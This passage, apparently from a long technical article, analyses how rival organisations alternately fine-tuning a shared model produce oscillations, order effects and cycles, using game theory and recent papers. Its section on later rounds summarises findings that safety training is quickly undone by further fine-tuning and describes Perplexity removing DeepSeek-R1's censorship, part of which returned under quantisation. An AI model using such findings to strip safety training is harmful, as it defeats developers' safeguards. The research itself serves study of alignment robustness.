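The model approaches this pattern from any starting point. When each turn covers a tenth of the distance, each full cycle removes 19% of the model's remaining distance from the pattern.

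Optimisation researchers often see this behaviour when they split one large loss into parts and take steps on the parts in turn. According to *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (2015), a constant step size typically leaves the method oscillating near the solution, by an amount roughly proportional to the step size. Shrinking the steps over time removes the oscillation but slows progress.

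*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) studies a linear classifier, a simple model that sorts examples into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. The classifier is trained on several tasks in a repeating cycle, with a fixed number of steps per task. The paper proves that if a single classifier can satisfy every task and the steps are small enough, the total loss goes to zero and the classifier approaches the one that training on all the data together would find. The amount it forgets in each cycle also shrinks to zero. So for this kind of model, alternation does no lasting harm when the organisations' demands are compatible.

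Jung and colleagues prove that the classifier converges to the unique minimum of the joint loss when the tasks conflict. Exact convergence in this case requires smaller steps as the planned number of cycles grows, because a fixed step would leave an oscillation like the one in the table. An engineer who controls the whole process can reduce the step size this way, but two rivals have no reason to do so.

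An anchor, which penalises distance from a reference model, can partly limit how far each organisation moves the weights. If each organisation trains until it can improve no further, with a penalty of β times the squared distance from the model it received, it moves 1/(1 + β) of the way to its own optimum. That is one tenth of the way for β = 9 and half for β = 1. If the penalty instead pulls toward a fixed original model at 0.2, β = 9 makes the model alternate between 0.18 and 0.28. Each organisation's turn then ends at the same point wherever it started, and the model stays close to the original rather than moving to the middle.

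### Why each organisation trains harder

Each organisation now chooses the share it covers in every turn and judges that choice by its own average squared error over the resulting cycle. This is a standard game because each organisation controls its own share.

If A covers a fraction a of the remaining distance to its target on each turn and B covers a fraction b, the model settles at b/(a + b − ab) after B's turn and (1 − a) times that number after A's. For example, if A covers 10% and B covers 20%, the model alternates between 0.643 and 0.714, much closer to B's target than before. Raising b always moves the model closer to 1 after B's turn and never moves it further away after A's turn. Each organisation therefore gains from training harder, whatever the other does.

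Suppose both start by covering a tenth of the distance. If A alone switches to covering the whole distance, the model alternates between 0 and 0.1, and A's average error falls from 0.251 to 0.005 while B's rises to 0.905. B's best response is to cover the whole distance too, which brings both errors to 0.5. That is about twice the error each started with, but neither can reduce its own error by changing alone.

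The total a + b is an ordinal potential for this game, since it rises exactly when the organisation that changes its share gains. It is highest when both organisations train all the way, so letting them choose how much to train leads to the widest possible swings. When the amount of training is instead small and fixed, the potential is the summed loss, and the model moves toward the middle.

Escalation hurts both sides here because squared error penalises large misses disproportionately. If each organisation's loss were simply its distance from its target, its average loss would be 0.5 in every row of the table, and escalation would waste only computing power. That waste, and the risk of damaging the model's other abilities, would presumably stop real organisations short of the extreme.

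The last organisation to train also has an advantage, which matters if the contest has a known end, such as a release date. If each turn moves the weights a tenth of the way to the model that organisation wants, the last to train ends with a squared error of 0.22 and the other with 0.28. If each turn moves them halfway, the errors are 0.11 and 0.44. If each turn moves them all the way, the last to train gets exactly the model it wants.

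### How order changes the result

To calculate the effect of order, we need the small change in B's gradient that the first approximation ignored. The *Hessian* H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, and it gives the change in B's gradient when the weights move. After A's step, B's gradient is approximately g_B − ηH_Bg_A. If A trains first and B second, the weights therefore end at

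θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_Bg_A

If B trains first, the same argument gives

θ_BA ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_Ag_B

The movement down the summed loss is common to both orders, so it cancels when we subtract:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_Bg_A − H_Ag_B)

The expression in brackets is the *Lie bracket* of the two updates, a standard geometric measure of how much the order of two movements matters. It is zero when A's step changes B's update by exactly as much as B's step changes A's.

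In the one-dimensional example, if we halve both losses so that η is the share of the distance to the optimum that each update covers, the bracket equals x − (x − 1) = 1. With η = 0.1, training A first and B second ends 0.01 higher than the opposite order from any starting point. Starting from 0.5, the two results are 0.505 and 0.495. If we repeat each order, every cycle keeps 81% of the gap and adds another 0.01, so the gap grows towards 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.053. This is the width of the swing in the first row of the table.

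The formula also shows that training last helps B when the model lies between the two targets, where the organisations want to move it in opposite directions. If the model instead starts at 2, beyond both targets, it ends at 1.72 if A trains first and at 1.71 if B does. B wants the model at 1, so it does slightly better by going first.

*Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis perspective* (Dherin, 2023) shows that two consecutive steps follow the downhill path of the summed loss plus a small penalty on steep slopes, with an extra push of η/2 times the Lie bracket. The penalty is compatible with a potential because it only adds a term to the function that the model descends. But by the cross-derivative test, the extra push can be the gradient of a function only if H_AH_B = H_BH_A, which is always true in one dimension but rarely in a network with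 many weights. The summed loss is therefore only an approximate potential, and the approximation gets worse as the steps get larger.

### Tests on language models

In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) used the Lie bracket to predict which of two training orders is better for a third loss, E. E could represent the interests of a user or regulator who doesn't get a turn to train the model. The method multiplies the gradient of E by the bracket, weight by weight, and sums the products. If the sum is negative, training on A first should give the lower loss on E. The calculation needs only the starting model, so nobody has to run both orders.

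Sweeney tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using different categories of data in place of rival organisations. The table shows how often the formula picked the better order, compared with 50% for guessing. Sweeney used the same initial calculation to predict the better order for twenty steps as for one.

| Type of training | One step on each dataset | Twenty steps on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
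| Imitating example answers | 98.1% | 73.1% |
| Learning from preference pairs | 98.9% | 72.2% |

A separate, longer test used Llama-3.2-1B, trained to continue ordinary text. The formula's accuracy was 93.0% after one step on each dataset, 81.5% after twenty and 65.3% after fifty. Some decline is unavoidable, because the formula uses slopes and curvatures at the starting point, and the model moves away from that point as it trains. Real fine-tuning runs often take many more than fifty steps, so the formula is of little use for whole turns of training.

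The choice of optimiser matters even more. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of recent gradients. With AdamW, Sweeney's accuracy after twenty steps was only 57.1%. One reason, according to *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026), is that the running averages make the order effect proportional to η rather than η², so halving the step size halves the effect instead of quartering it. This applies most directly to a developer who trains on both parties' data in one continuous run, because organisations that hand over only the weights would not pass on the running averages.

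AdamW also rescales each weight's step so that its length depends much less on the size of the gradient. The summed loss can then fail to act as a potential. In the one-dimensional example, if each organisation moved x the same fixed distance toward its own target on every turn, the two moves would cancel from almost any starting point between the targets, and the model would stay near where it began instead of moving to the middle.

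Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, examined how small a step has to be before order stops mattering. They trained only a small set of add-on weights in each of nine language models. For pairs of tasks, they measured the gap between the two training orders as a fraction of the movement common to both. When they calculated the bracket from the same batches of data, it predicted this fraction almost exactly, and the median ratio of measured to predicted values was 1.002.

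But the step size at which the gap reached a tenth of the common movement varied about a thousandfold between models and task pairs, so no single step size is safely small. The one-dimensional example shows one way this can happen. With η = 0.1, the gap is 17% of the common movement at x = 0.2 and 100% at x = 0.45, where the two organisations' steps nearly cancel. The order of training matters most, relative to progress, when the model is close to the compromise.

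Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also ran a stricter test, calculating the bracket from one sample of data, training on a second and measuring the effects on a third. Their rule for setting step sizes made the overall result invalid, and the qualifying cases missed both preregistered thresholds. Sweeney's high scores are therefore good evidence that the bracket captures the immediate effect of order, but its forecasts from fresh data are much less certain.

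The order of training also leaves a trace in the weights. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), Sweeney took pairs of models trained for one step on each of the same two datasets, in opposite orders, and compared the difference between their weights with the bracket. The comparison identified which model had which order in 92% of cases across four language models. The test requires both models and both datasets, and the trace fades with further training, so it would settle few real disputes about who trained a model last.

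### When a later turn makes the model forget

Researchers call the loss of earlier skills during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. Dherin conjectured that the Lie bracket might be linked to it, and Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested the idea on small image classifiers that learned task A and then task B. The rise in A's loss during training on B almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between training on A first and training on A last, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that the way the two quantities are defined comes close to guaranteeing this match. A network that trains on A last ends near its best possible performance on A, so the extra loss from training on A first is almost entirely forgetting.

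Kwapong also tested whether the bracket could predict forgetting early in training on B. When training on A ended, Kwapong saved A's gradient and the 20 directions in which A's loss curved most strongly, then discarded A's data. Within about the first 5% of the training steps on B, this summary and B's data were enough to estimate the bracket. Where the network had learned A well and forgot it slowly, ranking the runs by the size of the bracket predicted their order of eventual forgetting, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81. The correlations were 0.33 to 0.58 for a standard measure that adds up how far each weight has moved, giving more emphasis to the weights that are important for A.

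When forgetting was fast, the standard measure did at least as well, because the weights soon moved too far from the point the saved summary described. When the network had only half learned A, the bracket did not predict slow forgetting at all.

In Kwapong's experiments, models forgot an earlier task quickly when both tasks shared the same outputs and slowly when each task had its own. Training on task B cut average accuracy on a well-learned task A by 19 to 35 percentage points with shared outputs, compared with about 1 point with separate outputs. Two organisations that disagree about the same behaviour are probably closer to the shared-output case. An organisation that wanted an early warning of forgetting would need its rival's cooperation, because the calculation uses the rival's data.

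### How far a later round undoes an earlier one

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned language models with 2 to 8 billion weights in successive turns. In one experiment, they trained models to answer malicious requests safely and then trained them on unsafe answers. The share of safe answers quickly fell back to its baseline, however long the first round had lasted. Likewise, when they first trained models on data that made them broadly misbehave, a few steps on ordinary data removed most of the bad behaviour.

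A longer turn therefore gave little protection against the next one, as in the one-dimensional example, where an organisation that trains all the way to its target keeps the model there only until its rival does the same. The kind of data mattered more. Huang and colleagues compared safety datasets that ranged from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster from the same starting level. This happened even when the second round used a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety, so B can undo A's work without intending to.

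Their theory's explanation is that training on example answers raises the probability of answers in the new data at the expense of those the model currently gives. In the simplest version of their formula, the pull away from A's preferred answers is the total probability of those answers times their concentration, measured as the sum of their squared shares of that total. If the model gives A's preferred answers 90% of the time and always in the same words, the pull is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it divides that 90% equally among ten wordings, the pull is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Huang and colleagues could not measure these forces directly in large models, so their experiments show only that the behaviour is consistent with the theory.

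*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises an older explanation, the "elasticity" account of Ji and colleagues, which holds that models resist fine-tuning and tend to return to their original behaviour because the original training data vastly outweighs any fine-tuning set. Ji and colleagues found that reversing alignment was consistently easier than creating it. If so, an organisation whose target is close to the model's original behaviour covers more of the distance with the same amount of training, which is the same advantage B had above when it covered 20% to A's 10%.

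However, some effect of the earlier round remains. Huang and colleagues added a third round that repeated the data from the first, starting from models whose visible behaviour was back near the baseline. Models with a longer first round relearned faster. This was true for safe answers, broad misbehaviour, and positive and negative tone in film reviews. Two models can therefore score the same on a behavioural test but respond differently to the next organisation's training.

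The one-dimensional example leaves out this effect because only the model's current behaviour matters in it. If the effect persisted over many turns, each organisation would cover more of the distance every time, and the swings would widen even if no organisation trained for longer. Huang and colleagues stopped after three rounds and used limited data, so it is unknown whether this would happen in a long contest.

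### A released model that became two

The clearest real case of one organisation retraining another's model involves DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released publicly. On topics that China censors, the model often gave what The Decoder's article *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* called pre-approved Communist Party messaging. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained the model to remove this censorship and released the result as *R1 1776*. Its model card describes a test on more than 1,000 examples of sensitive topics and reports that the new model reasons as well as the original.

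Perplexity's changes were less secure than that test suggested. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 with a form that stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit form refused ten groups of topics, none of which the standard form refused. Perplexity had been serving a compressed form to its customers, and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Rounding the weights had brought back part of DeepSeek's behaviour without any retraining to censor, possibly because some of Perplexity's changes to the weights were small enough to be lost in the rounding.

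*DeepSeek-R1's Update Leads All Open Models and Brings It Up to Date* reports that DeepSeek built its next version, R1-0528, from its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so it did not train Perplexity's weights further. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528 stated official Party positions more bluntly than the original R1, which had relied on subtler methods such as leaving out facts. DeepSeek disclosed little about how it trained the new version, so we cannot tell whether Perplexity's release influenced it.

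Perplexity changed a copy of DeepSeek's model and the original stayed as it was, so each company could move its own version toward its own target without compromising. The summed loss applies only when both organisations can train the same copy and neither can switch to a separate one, for example because a single service runs the model or because retraining a separate copy costs too much. When the weights are public, the two organisations compete for users rather than over a shared model.

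## Organisations that each control a separate part of the model

Organisations that control separate parts of a model cannot overwrite each other's work. But for some pairs of goals, at least one of the two organisations will always want to change its own part.

In a hypothetical case, an auditor and a product team each control one *adapter*, a small trainable add-on, on a shared base model whose weights stay frozen. The model answers medical and legal questions. The team uses its adapter to relax the rules in one of these two areas, and the auditor uses its adapter to add checks in one area. The auditor wants to add checks in the area where the team has relaxed the rules, while the team wants the checks to be in the other area.

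| Auditor checks | Team relaxes | Auditor's payoff | Team's payoff | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical | medical | 1 | −1 | team |
| medical | legal | −1 | 1 | auditor |
| legal | legal | 1 | −1 | team |
| legal | medical | −1 | 1 | auditor |

This is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The mover gains 2 at each of the four moves down the table and back to the top, so the gains add up to 8 and the game has no exact potential. Since every move helps the mover, the game has no ordinal potential either, and no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose an area at random with equal chances.

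Opposed goals don't have to produce this. The two principals in the dial game wanted opposite things, yet that game had an exact potential. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives a starker example. One player picks x and has a loss of x² + y², while the other picks y and has a loss of −(x² + y²). Their interests are exactly opposed, but x² − y² is a potential because neither player's best choice depends on what the other does. In matching pennies, each player's best choice does depend on the other's, since the auditor tries to match the team's choice and the team tries to avoid a match.

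### Small steps around the equilibrium

Real adapters can change gradually. Let x be the tilt of the auditor's checks, positive toward medical questions and negative toward legal ones, and let y be the tilt of the team's relaxed rules. The auditor's loss is −xy and the team's is xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither can reduce its loss alone. Raising y strengthens the auditor's incentive to raise x, but raising x weakens the team's incentive to raise y by the same amount, so the game fails the cross-derivative test. The summed loss guided organisations that trained the same weights, but it cannot do so here because it is zero everywhere.

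Suppose both take a gradient step of size η at the same time. The new x is x + ηy and the new y is y − ηx. Squaring and adding gives

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step, so the distance grows by 64% over 100 steps. The adapters circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and end each lap about 37% further out than the last. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. The path is a true circle only in the limit of infinitely small steps. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this game, with the signs swapped, as its simplest example of a game that conserves a quantity, here x² + y².

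Taking turns stops the growth. If the auditor moves first and the team responds to the auditor's new setting, x² + y² + ηxy stays constant. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium always stays between 0.976 and 1.026, so the adapters never converge to it.

### How an anchor stops the rotation

Now suppose each organisation also pays a penalty for moving its adapter away from zero, where the adapter has no effect on the base model. The auditor's penalty is (c/2)x² and the team's is (c/2)y², where c is the strength of the anchor. If both move at once, the new x is (1 − ηc)x + ηy and the new y is (1 − ηc)y − ηx. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by

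(1 − ηc)² + η²

The adapters settle if this number is below 1, which happens when η²(1 + c²) is less than 2ηc, or

η < 2c / (1 + c²)

For c = 0.1, the limit is about 0.198. The table shows the distance from the equilibrium after 100 rounds with η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

| | No anchor | Anchor of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| They take turns | 1.02 | 0.37 |

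The anchored game still has no exact potential, because each principal's penalty depends only on that principal's own choice and so leaves the cross-derivatives unequal. A potential can therefore lead principals to a stable outcome, but they can also reach one without it.

Strengthening the anchor raises the step-size limit until c = 1, where the limit is 1. Beyond that the limit falls, because the pull toward zero starts to overshoot. If the organisations take turns, the same calculation gives a limit of 2/(1 + c). This allows much larger steps when the anchor is weak, up to about 1.82 for c = 0.1.

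The largest safe step depends more on the stakes, b, than on the strength of the anchor, c. If the losses are −bxy and bxy, the limit for simultaneous moves is 2c/(b² + c²), so doubling b cuts it to about a quarter when the anchor is weak. Balduzzi and colleagues tested c = 1 and b = 10, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.0198. Their runs settled extremely slowly with a step of 0.01, diverged slowly with 0.032 and diverged fast with 0.1.

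A weak anchor has little effect on where the adapters settle. With c = 0.1, if the penalties pulled toward an old version with both tilts at 1, the adapters would settle at about x = 0.11 and y = −0.09, close to the original equilibrium.

The anchor also has to stay fixed. Suppose each organisation trains to its optimum every round, with a penalty of strength c on distance from its own latest version. The auditor then moves from x to x + y/c, which is a gradient step of size 1/c. An anchor of strength 10 that resets every round therefore reproduces the 64% spiral exactly.

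### Splitting a game into two parts

Most real contests would mix pursuit with some shared or private interest in a particular outcome. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show how to separate these. Draw a point for every combination of choices and an arrow for every change by one player, and label each arrow with the mover's gain. They prove that any finite game splits in exactly one way into three parts:

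- A nonstrategic part holds payoffs that a player cannot affect, such as a fee the team earns whenever the auditor checks medical questions. It changes how well the players do but not what they should choose.
- In the potential part, every gain is a difference in one function, as in a potential game.
- In the *harmonic* part, the gains on arrows into each combination equal the gains on arrows out of it, so incentives circulate and never lead to a resting place.

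Matching pennies is purely harmonic. To add a potential part, suppose the team earns a bonus of 3 for relaxing the legal rules, because more customers ask legal questions.

| Move | Harmonic part | Potential part | Mover's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team: medical to legal, while the auditor checks medical | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Auditor: medical to legal, to follow the team | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Team: legal to medical, while the auditor checks legal | 2 | −3 | −1 |
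| Auditor: legal to medical, to follow the team | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With only the harmonic part, the pursuit would never end. With only the potential part, the team would relax the legal rules, and the auditor would have no reason to prefer either area. Together, the two parts produce an equilibrium in which both players choose legal questions and the team accepts the auditor's checks to get the bonus. If the bonus were below 2, each of the four moves would still benefit the player making it, and the pursuit would continue as if there were no bonus.

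In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) use this split to compute a score. The score is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of both parts' sizes, where a part's size is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. A potential game scores 1 and matching pennies scores 0. The game with a bonus of 3 scores 0.51, and with a bonus of 1 it would score 0.26.

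When two players have two choices each, simple algebra gives two thresholds for the score. Below about 0.37, the potential part is too small to reverse any of the arrows, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Above about 0.63, it must reverse at least one, so such an equilibrium exists. Between the two thresholds, whether one exists depends on which arrows the potential part affects.

Bichler and colleagues found similar thresholds in larger games with random payoffs, where all players updated at once under a standard learning rule. Play rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. This is largely because the rule can settle only where every player has a strictly best fixed choice, and low-scoring games often have no such point. But even among games that had one, play reached equilibrium more often when the score was higher.

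Average scores fell with more players or choices, which is discouraging for a model with many adapters. But random payoffs are a poor guide to any particular contest. Among the auctions tested, those in which only the winner pays scored much higher than one in which every bidder pays. Learning converged in the winner-pays auctions but failed in the all-pay auction.

For smooth games, Balduzzi and colleagues make the corresponding split using a square matrix of second derivatives, which measure how each player's gradient changes with each setting. In the anchored adapter game, the matrix has rows (c, −1) and (1, c). Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same when rows and columns are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. Here the symmetric part is the anchor, with rows (c, 0) and (0, c), and the antisymmetric part is the pursuit, with rows (0,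 −1) and (1, 0).

A game whose matrix is symmetric everywhere is a potential game. If the matrix is antisymmetric everywhere, infinitely small steps conserve a quantity and never settle. When it has both symmetric and antisymmetric parts, the anchor's sign determines whether small steps lead inward or outward, while the pursuit bends the path and limits how large the steps can be. If c were negative, meaning that each organisation gained by moving further from zero, the adapters would spiral outward at any step size. In a neural network the matrix changes as the weights change, so a prediction made at one setting of the weights may not hold at another.

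### Removing the rotation between neural networks

The best-known contest between separately trained networks is the generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Balduzzi and colleagues trained one on points that formed 16 clusters. With simultaneous gradient steps, the generator began producing points in only a few clusters and later switched between clusters, which they compare to cycling in the simple game. The problem therefore extends beyond two-number examples, although the same researchers controlled both networks.

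Balduzzi and colleagues use the antisymmetric part to adjust every step toward the equilibrium. In the adapter game, the correction is λx for the auditor and λy for the team, where λ sets its strength, which is the same as an anchor of strength λ at zero. With the correction, the generator learned all 16 clusters. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an adjusted step may raise a player's own loss, which they accept because they want the networks to settle. An auditor and a product team would need some agreement before either accepted steps that could raise its own loss.

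A fixed order of play is another remedy. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) studies a leader who moves slowly and anticipates a faster follower's response. In the paper's experiments with generative adversarial networks, this removed the rotation. The adapter game shows why. With an anchor of 0.1, the team's best response to x is y = −10x. An auditor who anticipates this has a loss of 10x² + 0.05x², which is lowest at x = 0, so it goes straight to the equilibrium instead of rotating around it. For this to work, the auditor has to know how the team will respond as well as move first.

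### Which cycles last

In matching pennies, a disturbance moves play to a different cycle, and play does not return to the original one. In some other games, a cycle attracts nearby play. For example, suppose the model also answers financial questions, and the three areas form a circle: medical, legal, financial, then medical again. If the auditor and the team choose the same area, the auditor gets 1 and the team gets 0. If the team's choice is one area ahead of the auditor's, the team gets 1 and the auditor gets 0. Otherwise, both get −1.

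This game has the same structure as an example Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Starting from a match, the team moves one area ahead, the auditor catches up, and after six moves they are back where they started. At each point in this cycle, only one change benefits whoever makes it, and that change leads to the next point.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, provide a test for whether such a cycle is stable, meaning that play from a range of nearby starting points ends up following it. They consider two learning rules: best-response dynamics, in which each player responds to the others' average past play, and replicator dynamics, in which each player gradually shifts toward choices that earn more than its current average.

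The test keeps a running total of what each choice would have earned. While play stays at one combination, these totals change at constant rates, and a player switches when another choice's total catches up. Each stage of the cycle therefore multiplies the list of totals by a known matrix, and the product of these matrices covers a whole lap. For the cycle to be stable, some pattern of totals must keep its proportions while growing by a factor above 1 on each lap, must outgrow every other pattern, and must make the players switch in the right order. A computer can check this quickly for any proposed cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that the same cycles are stable under both learning rules.

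In matching pennies, each lap returns the totals to their starting values, so the factor is 1. The cycle continues forever, but it is not stable in this sense. In the three-area game, under best-response dynamics, each stage eventually lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before, so the totals grow roughly 270-fold per lap. If one stage lasts 10 days, the next three last about 25, 65 and 165 days, so an observer could easily mistake a late stage for a settled outcome.

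The organisations' payoffs on the cycle always add up to 1, while at the equilibrium, where both choose among the three areas at random, each gets 0 on average. A developer who forced them to settle at the equilibrium would therefore reduce their combined payoff.

### What preferences alone can predict

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle with no profitable exit, like the one in the three-area game, attracts nearby play under replicator dynamics. Applying this result requires knowing only which changes each player prefers, not by how much. An outsider could probably learn that much about an auditor and a product team, so it would be useful to know how much can be predicted from such information in general.

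*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) examines how far players' preferences predict where play settles under a broad family of learning rules that favour choices with high cumulative payoffs. If learning keeps play near some set of outcomes, no player can strictly gain by a change that moves play from a combination of fixed choices in the set to one outside it. A converse holds when the set is a block, which limits each player to certain choices and includes every combination of them. If every change out of the block leaves the player who makes it worse off, play that starts nearby converges to the block.

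The converse can fail for sets of other shapes. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two choices each, in which learning drifts away from a set of combinations even though the set has no profitable exit. This happens because players mix their choices while learning. One player gains by switching at some combinations, where the switch leads to another combination in the set, but not at the one where it would leave the set. When the other two players are both mixing, switching can be profitable on average, so the player shifts toward it and play sometimes lands outside the set. Abbadi and colleagues also show four games that have identical preferences and differ in just one payoff, but in which play ends up in different places.

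They therefore offer a sufficient condition based on payoffs. For each pair of combinations, one inside the set and one outside it, they add up what each player would gain by switching alone to its part of the outside combination. If the sum is negative for every pair, the set attracts nearby play. For replicator dynamics, sums of zero are also allowed if the set has no profitable or break-even exit. In the three-area game, one pair consists of both players on medical questions, inside the set, and financial checks with relaxed legal rules, outside it. The auditor would lose 1 by switching alone and the team would gain 1, so the sum is zero. No pair gives a positive sum, so the cycle meets the replicator version of the condition.

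### Why the average can settle when the model does not

Many theorems about learning in games concern average play over time. In the smooth adapter game without an anchor, turn-taking keeps the adapters at a distance of about 1 from the equilibrium forever, but their average position converges to it. Each round changes x by 0.1y, so the average of y over T rounds equals the total change in x divided by 0.1T. Since x stays between about −1 and 1, the average of y is within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 rounds. The same argument applies to the average of x.

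Users, however, deal with the current version. For half of every lap, x and y have opposite signs, so the checks lean away from the area where the team has relaxed the rules. If a round takes a week, this happens in two periods of about 16 weeks in each 63-week lap. A report that averaged the adapters' settings over several years would show both the checks and the rules as balanced.

A developer could implement the average by sending each request to a randomly chosen past version. Averaging the saved adapters into one would also work in this game, giving x = y = 0, but a neural network with averaged weights might not behave like the average of the original networks.

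The average position also converges only under some conditions. If both organisations move at once, with steps of 0.1 and no limits or anchor, after 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. Their average position is about 1.4 from the equilibrium, which is also further than where they began. In the three-area game, each stage accounts for about 61% of the total elapsed time when it ends, so the average keeps moving with the play.

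When averages do converge, the result may be weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues note that the general guarantee covers only *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are patterns of joint play in which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often claim that learning reaches a stricter kind of equilibrium. The difference can be large. Bichler and colleagues point out that in a coarse correlated equilibrium, every player might always make a choice that is worse than some alternative, whatever the others do.

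## Preference training when the group's ranking is circular

The auditor and the product team kept cycling because each responded to the other. A model can also cycle without such responses, if a developer keeps retraining it on the pooled votes of principals whose preferences never change.

Suppose the developer, the regulator and the bank from the first example each rank three ways to handle a risky question about money: a plain answer, an answer with a warning, and a refusal.

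| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | plain | warning | refusal |
| Regulator | warning | refusal | plain |
| Bank | refusal | plain | warning |

The bank would rather give no advice. If the chatbot does give advice, the bank prefers to leave out the warning, because a warning would suggest that the bank knew the advice was risky.

Each principal is consistent, and their rankings are rotations of one another. But majority votes of two to one rank the answers in a circle. The developer and the bank prefer plain answers to warnings, the developer and the regulator prefer warnings to refusals, and the regulator and the bank prefer refusals to plain answers. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the 18th-century mathematician who described it.

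### Why no reward score fits a circle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority means a lead of log 2, or about 0.69, in reward. Plain answers would need to score 0.69 above warnings, warnings 0.69 above refusals, and refusals 0.69 above plain answers. Differences between scores must add up to zero around any loop, but these add up to 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same majorities to show that no reward can match all three votes.

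Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the vote shares exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. This is the loop test for an exact potential, applied to answers instead of players' choices. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that, under standard assumptions, some reward ranks every pair of answers as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A reward is thus a potential function on answers, and no such function exists for the pooled preferences of these three principals.

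A developer can still fit scores to the votes. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so one round of training leaves the reference model unchanged. Repeated training can have a very different result.

### The update and its three settings

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied repeated training with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that works from the vote shares directly and needs no reward model. IPO maximizes the chance that the model's answer beats an answer drawn from the training data, minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight in the earlier formula, so a large β now means a weak anchor and an aggressive update. The best model gives answer i a probability proportional to

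(reference probability of i) × e^(βw_i)

where w_i is the answer's win rate, meaning its average chance of beating an answer from the data. An answer counts as having a 50% chance against itself.

If the data contains equal numbers of plain answers, warnings and refusals, each wins 50% of the time, and training does not change the model. If the data is 60% plain answers and 20% each of the others, refusals win 57% of the time, plain answers 50% and warnings 43%. Training then increases refusals, because they beat plain answers, which are the most common response.

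When the developer repeats this, the current model can influence both the reference and the data. Chen and colleagues describe the process with three settings:

- α is how far the anchor follows the current model. At 0 the original reference stays in place, and at 1 the latest model replaces it every round. In between, the reference probabilities are proportional to (current probability)^α × (original probability)^(1−α).
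- β is how aggressive each update is.
- λ is the share of the training data that comes from the current model. The rest comes from a fixed source.

### When the even mixture becomes unstable

Suppose the original reference and the fixed data both contain the three answers in equal shares. A model that gives each answer a third of the time then stays unchanged. To see whether a slightly different model returns to this mixture, let its probabilities of plain answers, warnings and refusals be 1/3 + d_1, 1/3 + d_2 and 1/3 + d_3, where the three deviations add up to zero. Let a be the majority's margin over one half.

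Plain answers beat warnings and lose to refusals by the same margin, so their win rate is 1/2 + aλ(d_2 − d_3). Near the even mixture, a small change in an answer's exponent changes its probability by about a third as much. The new deviation for plain answers is therefore approximately

αd_1 + (aβλ/3)(d_2 − d_3)

and the other two follow the same pattern. The part with α shrinks the old deviations without changing their direction. The other part is a multiple of the list (d_2 − d_3, d_3 − d_1, d_1 − d_2). This list is at right angles to (d_1, d_2, d_3), because multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products gives zero, and it is √3 times as long. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the squared distance from the even mixture by

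α² + a²β²λ²/3

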